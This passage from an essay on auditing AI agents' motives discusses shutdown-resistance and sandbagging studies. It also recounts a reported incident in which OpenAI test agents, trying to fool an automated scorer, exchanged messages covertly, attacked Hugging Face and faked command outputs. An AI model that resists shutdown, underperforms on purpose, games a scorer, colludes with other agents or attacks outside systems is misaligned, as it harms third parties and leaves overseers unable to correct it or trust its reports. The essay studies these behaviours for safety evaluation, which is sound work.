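Palisade's clarifications worked less well. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, clearer instructions reduced the behaviour without ending it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that the instruction's wording and position affected the behaviour. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own environment and found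 it less effective than DeepMind's wording.

Discussing the Google DeepMind results, one critic argued that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction not to avoid it. On this view, clearer instructions override the models' reasoning without removing it, and similar reasoning could lead to other unwanted acts that nobody has thought to forbid. A defender of the study replied that avoiding one shutdown to finish one task isn't evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

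The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In many of the episodes where the model resisted, it did so deliberately in the sense used here, because it was trying to finish its task. The effect of clarifying the instructions is evidence against survival as the objective, but it doesn't show that the resistance was a slip. It also suggests the problem is easier to fix, at least where developers can foresee the conflict.

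The test can miss an agent that has another objective but usually obeys explicit orders, because such an agent would also stop when someone clarified the instructions. Telling Gemini that it would be wiped was a sensible way to look for such an agent, since one that valued survival would have more reason to resist. However, Gemini may not have believed the threat. In the version that warned of a possible shutdown, 89% of its non-compliant episodes included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

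Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, found a similar ambiguity in a test of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. According to a file shown to the model, if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. This could suggest that it wanted to avoid those consequences, but its reasoning suggested a different motive. According to the instructions, the developers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often took this to mean that they wanted a low score.

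After Gerson and Aditya revised the instructions, the rate fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to 0% for o3. They conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. This conclusion is a little strong, because their revisions did more than clarify what the developers wanted. One marked the passage about consequences as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes with a note that models wouldn't see it. Either could have made a model that cared about deployment pay less attention to the threat. The evidence is weaker for o3 because the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning.

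### Blocking the route

An agent that acts to get a particular result may look for another way to get it when the usual way fails. The auditor could lock the door on route A and see what the delivery agent does. An agent whose navigation has failed might keep driving at the locked door. One that wanted the documents might try another entrance or ask someone to let it in.

The auditor needs to choose alternative routes that distinguish between the possible objectives. If the only other way through is also short, an agent in a hurry and an agent looking for documents will both take it. The auditor should instead offer a short new corridor that avoids the room and a long one that leads into it. An agent in a hurry would take the short corridor, and an agent looking for documents would take the long one.

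If an agent repeatedly finds new ways to reach the same result, that is strong evidence that the result matters to it, because a simple fault would rarely do this. Giving up is much weaker evidence that the anomaly was an accident, because the agent may not have found the other entrance, or may not have wanted the photographs enough to make a long detour.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

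Real incidents sometimes contain unplanned obstacles of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated" by wanting to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than by wanting to steal the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators had over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

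Three pieces of evidence support this conclusion. First, many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. Second, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings that the test asked them to retrieve, but did not use them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. Third, the attack grew out of projects to fool the scorer, and the agents hoped that records of other test runs would reveal how the scorer worked.

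OpenAI hadn't included the check the agents expected, but their false belief that it had explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. It also makes the incident resemble the locked-door test, because when the agents thought one way of cheating would fail, they tried several others, all aimed at a passing score. Random error is a very poor explanation of that pattern.

METR adds that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The number of participants is weaker evidence than it might seem, because agents that share the same weights and read the same messages don't decide independently.

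METR calls its answers preliminary, and says that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and that these were often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from its data, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that the agents being studied had faked. The fakes METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out others. The agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, and the tampering METR saw was meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, which is somewhat reassuring.

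The biggest limitation is that METR couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't rerun the incident under different conditions. It would be useful to give the agents the same tasks in a safe copy of the environment and convincingly show them that the scorer checks only the secret string. If METR is right, most of them should submit the string and stop. If they wanted access to Hugging Face for some other reason, they should continue. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

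### Stated reasons

Without reruns, METR had to rely mainly on what the agents did and wrote. An agent's reasoning is often the best place to find possible motives, as R1's misunderstanding about deployment shows, but it is less reliable for deciding between them. When Kimi K2.5 explained its warnings to investors, it gave many reasons at once. Ethical concern wasn't the most common, even though removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

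An explanation can also be misleading because the model may have made its decision before the text announces it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning about a grid and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a choice, the model had settled on its move before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

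Later text may therefore justify a choice that the model has already made. Earlier text still seems to matter, because when Okcu and colleagues transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the transplanted text. An auditor could similarly delete a sentence about the documents from the delivery agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. If the agent still crosses, that sentence probably wasn't necessary for the decision, though the agent could have reached the same thought again.

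A capable agent could also make a deliberate act look like a failure, both in what it does and in the reasons it gives.

### Beliefs and goals inside the network

Internal evidence can help when behaviour and explanations leave several possibilities open. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read information about the grid from their agent's internal values. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This makes it more plausible that some inefficient moves were sensible given what the agent represented, just as an old floor plan could explain a trip through the restricted room.

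Okcu and colleagues measured how much an agent loses by acting against its apparent beliefs. They used probes to estimate what the agent believed about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is the expected value that the agent loses by its choice, compared with the best choice given those beliefs:

gap = max_a E[value of a] − E[value of the action taken]

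Suppose an internal probe suggests that the delivery agent has an 80% belief that route A enters the restricted room, and that crossing the room is as bad as five extra minutes of travel. On average, route A is then as bad as 4 extra minutes, compared with 1 for the longer route B, so taking A gives a gap of 3 minutes. The agent would also gain 0.2 minutes on average from finding out where route A leads before choosing, because 20% of the time it could safely save a minute. Okcu and colleagues measure this gain separately so that they don't confuse acting on poor information with ignoring good information.

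Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move before reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimated beliefs also became less certain after reasoning, so reasoning seemed to bring the agent's moves closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. In three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way. However, these reports came from questioning the model separately, so it may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

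The inferred values are a bigger weakness. On new states, they predicted the agent's move only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. Part of the measured gap could come from poor estimates of what the agent values. An audit of the delivery agent would have the same problem. A gap of 3 might mean that the agent slipped, or that the auditor's estimate left out the value the agent places on photographing documents.

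To find out, the auditor could look for an internal representation of the documents, remove it, and see whether the crossings stop. If they did, and removing unrelated representations of similar size did not stop them, that would be good evidence that the documents influenced the choice. Continued crossings would be harder to interpret, because the documents might be irrelevant or the edit might have missed the information the delivery agent was using. Okcu and colleagues could decode a lot of task information from their model, but editing its internal values during reasoning gave them only limited control over its moves.
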